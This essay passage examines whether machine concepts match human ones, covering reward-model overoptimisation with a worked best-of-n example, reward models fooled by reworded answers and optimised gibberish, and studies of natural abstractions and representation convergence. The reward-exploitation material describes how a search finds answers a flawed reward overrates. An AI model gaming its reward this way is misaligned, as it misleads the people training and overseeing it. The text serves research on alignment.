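How much these failures matter depends on how the concept is used. If a company uses a model to sort ordinary customer complaints, and the model misroutes about 1% of them, average agreement with people is enough. Average agreement is no longer enough when another system searches for inputs that score highly on the concept.

Developers do this when they train language models with a reward model, a network that learns from people's preferences to score answers. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers to one question. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% some superficial trait that the reward model wrongly counts as quality.

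| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Superficial trait | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Mediocre | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Bad | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

If we draw two different answers at random, the reward ranks them correctly 92% of the time, because nearly all pairs consist of the good answer and the mediocre one. Now suppose the system draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

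| Answers drawn | Average reward of the one kept | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

A little selection helps because it replaces mediocre answers with good ones. But if the search increases to 100 draws with the same reward model, the bad answer appears at least once 87% of the time, and the system picks it whenever it appears.

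An imperfect reward does not always fail like this. It depends on whether the reward misjudges the answers the search moves toward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks them all correctly. In the example, the reward also underrates the good answer by 0.28, which would do no harm if the bad answer scored below 0.62.

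When a reward is the target for optimisation, no bad answer within reach of the search must outscore the good ones. This requirement differs from each of the four kinds of match. Robust match covers only small changes to ordinary inputs, and a search can go much further. Global match is stricter than necessary, since it doesn't matter if the reward confuses two bad answers that both score low.

Current reward models are not robust to rewriting that should not affect which of two answers is better. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested ten leading reward models on pairs of answers rewritten in this way. In the original maths problems, the right answer always appeared in one format and the wrong answer in another. Swapping the formats reduced one model's accuracy from above 95% to 73%, so it had been judging partly by format.

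Wu and colleagues also trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores, a method similar to adversarial training but milder. On the hardest set of conversations, the loss of accuracy from rewriting fell from 16.6 points to 8.7. But more than half of that reduction came from a drop in accuracy on the original texts, from 70.6% to 66.4%. Accuracy on the rewritten texts rose only from 54.1% to 57.7%. Language models trained with the new reward model still gave better answers.

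A search that isn't restricted to ordinary language finds much larger errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used optimisation to look for high-scoring text. A reward model that ranked first on a standard benchmark gave answers written by GPT-5 an average score of 17.5 and random gibberish an average of −3.4. Gibberish found by the search averaged 33.6 in one version of the experiment and 43.8 in another. Testing with random gibberish alone would have suggested that the reward model handles gibberish well. Training usually penalises a language model for drifting far from its starting point. Zhang and colleagues removed that penalty, so their result shows that the errors exist but not how often normal training would reach them.

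### Are adversarial examples a small version of the alignment problem?

Stanislav Fort, who worked on both studies of perceptual manifolds, argues that the problem carries over from images to human values. People can recognise a tortoise but can't write down the rule they use, so they teach it to a network through labelled pictures. The network then agrees with them on nearly all new pictures, but a search can find a slightly altered version of almost any picture on which they disagree. Human values are also hard to write down, and developers convey them through examples and ratings. Fort therefore expects models to agree with people on average but to fail in rare, serious cases that ordinary tests miss.

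Fort concludes that researchers should solve the vision problem first, because it is smaller and has clear benchmarks. Salvatore and colleagues likewise call it a "warmup problem" and suggest that getting desirable behaviour over all possible images and texts may be harder still. Fort also doubts that adversarial training can scale, because it corrects errors one at a time in a space too large to cover.

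That last point is too strong, because adversarial training does make networks more robust on new images, though progress is slow and expensive.

A more basic objection is that most systems mainly meet inputs that nobody designed to fool them. This objection is reasonable for the model that sorts complaints but weak for a reward model, because training against the reward is itself a search for high scores. Developers can use defences that an image benchmark rules out, such as stopping the search early, comparing several reward models or having people read the results. People would catch the gibberish at once, but they might miss a fluent, persuasive answer that is wrong.

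The analogy may also overstate how useful vision is as practice for alignment. People agree much more about what counts as a tortoise than about values, so a photograph benchmark leaves out part of the alignment problem. A network could also pass the benchmark without having human concepts, as Reznik and colleagues' results for robust networks suggest.

### Reasons to expect similar concepts

Fort's analogy focuses on the rare cases where people and machines disagree, while John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, asks why they agree so often. His *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* proposes that only a small summary of most systems matters to anything far away from them. For example, someone heating a room needs to know the air temperature but not the position of every molecule. According to the hypothesis, these summaries are the concepts people use, and many kinds of mind or machine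 will learn roughly the same ones. This would make alignment much simpler, because developers could refer to human concepts that a machine already has.

*Natural Latents* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives conditions that guarantee one agent's concept has a translation into another's. Suppose we toss a bent coin 2,000 times. Either half of the tosses is enough to estimate the coin's bias, and once we know the bias, the first half doesn't help us predict the second. A quantity with both properties is a natural latent, and the paper proves that these conditions are necessary and sufficient for the guarantee. The agents still have to work out which words refer to which quantities.

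The first property also gives some protection against attack. An attacker must change 200 tosses to shift the estimated bias by ten percentage points. But an attacker can change every pixel in an image slightly, and a network may not use all the evidence that remains. Natural abstractions would therefore support feature match and ordinary match, but they don't imply robust match, because two agents can have approximately the same concept and still disagree in rare cases that a search would find.

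It's also unclear how far the hypothesis extends. A comment on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that abstractions can be useful without being unique, since rival scientific schools can each have useful concepts for the same phenomenon. Alignment becomes much easier only if people and machines settle on the same concepts. Wentworth is more confident that the things people care about are natural abstractions than that human values themselves are. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of the research programme that also formalises some of its proofs, criticises the programme's progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

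### Do different networks converge?

Huh and colleagues proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if some learn from text and others from images. Their main test used 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia with captions. For each picture, an image network found the ten most similar pictures, and a language model found the ten captions most similar to its caption. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common.

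Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, repeated this test with larger collections. With 1,024 items, one pair of networks scored 0.135, which means they shared between one and two neighbours out of ten. Chance would give about 0.01. With 15 million items, the score fell to 0.008. The larger test is stricter because each item has much closer neighbours. For a photograph of a car, the nearest neighbours in the image network may be cars in the same pose, while those in the language model are captions about the same make. Pairs of networks trained on the same kind of data continued to agree. Koepke and colleagues conclude that image and language networks share broad categories but arrange the details differently, and that stronger language models don't close the gap.

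Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can also get higher similarity scores by chance, partly because researchers compare every pair of layers and report the best score. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by measuring how high the scores were when the items were shuffled so that they no longer matched. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. Networks still agreed on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart they were. Koepke and colleagues reply that among only a thousand items, the ten nearest neighbours reflect little more than broad categories.

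Researchers still interpret this evidence differently. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming", but finds no consensus on what networks are converging to. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that the hypothesis could lead researchers to mistake spurious correlations for real representation, and recommends studying what a network uses its internal states for. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) notes that the conflicting measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) accepts this variety and describes what two models share as the set of criteria on which they agree.

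At most, these results support a coarse feature match on ordinary inputs, and mainly between one network and another. Networks can resemble each other without resembling people. For example, Ilyas and colleagues attributed the transfer of attacks between image networks to shared patterns that people don't use, and sharing those patterns would also be a form of convergence. None of these tests involved searching for the worst small change to an input, so they aren't evidence for or against a robust match.

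### Teaching machines human concepts

Developers can train networks to match human judgements more closely instead of waiting for convergence. In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained a model to imitate people's judgements about which images are alike, then used it to adjust several existing vision networks. The adjusted networks came closer to human judgements at every level, from fine distinctions to broad categories, and performed better on images unlike their training data. This supports ordinary match and a form of feature match, since the networks now relate things to one another more as people do. But performing well on unfamiliar images is a much easier test than withstanding the worst change within a budget.

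Research on concept alignment treats shared concepts as a goal in their own right. In *Concept Alignment* (2024), Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues argue that people and AI systems must align the concepts they use to understand the world before they can align values. An earlier paper, *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023), analyses the problem for machines that infer people's preferences from their actions.

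Suppose a visitor always takes the stairs because they don't realise that an unmarked door in the lobby leads to a lift. If a machine models the visitor as knowing about the lift, it will infer that they like climbing stairs. Rane and colleagues show that ignoring a person's concepts can produce systematic errors of this kind. Their method reduces these errors by inferring the person's concepts and values together.

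Success here means the machine represents a situation as the person does, well enough to infer what that person values. This is feature match in the situations people actually face, and the impossibility theorems don't rule it out. But a machine that pursued those values as hard as it could would create new situations, including some where its concepts had never been compared with the person's.
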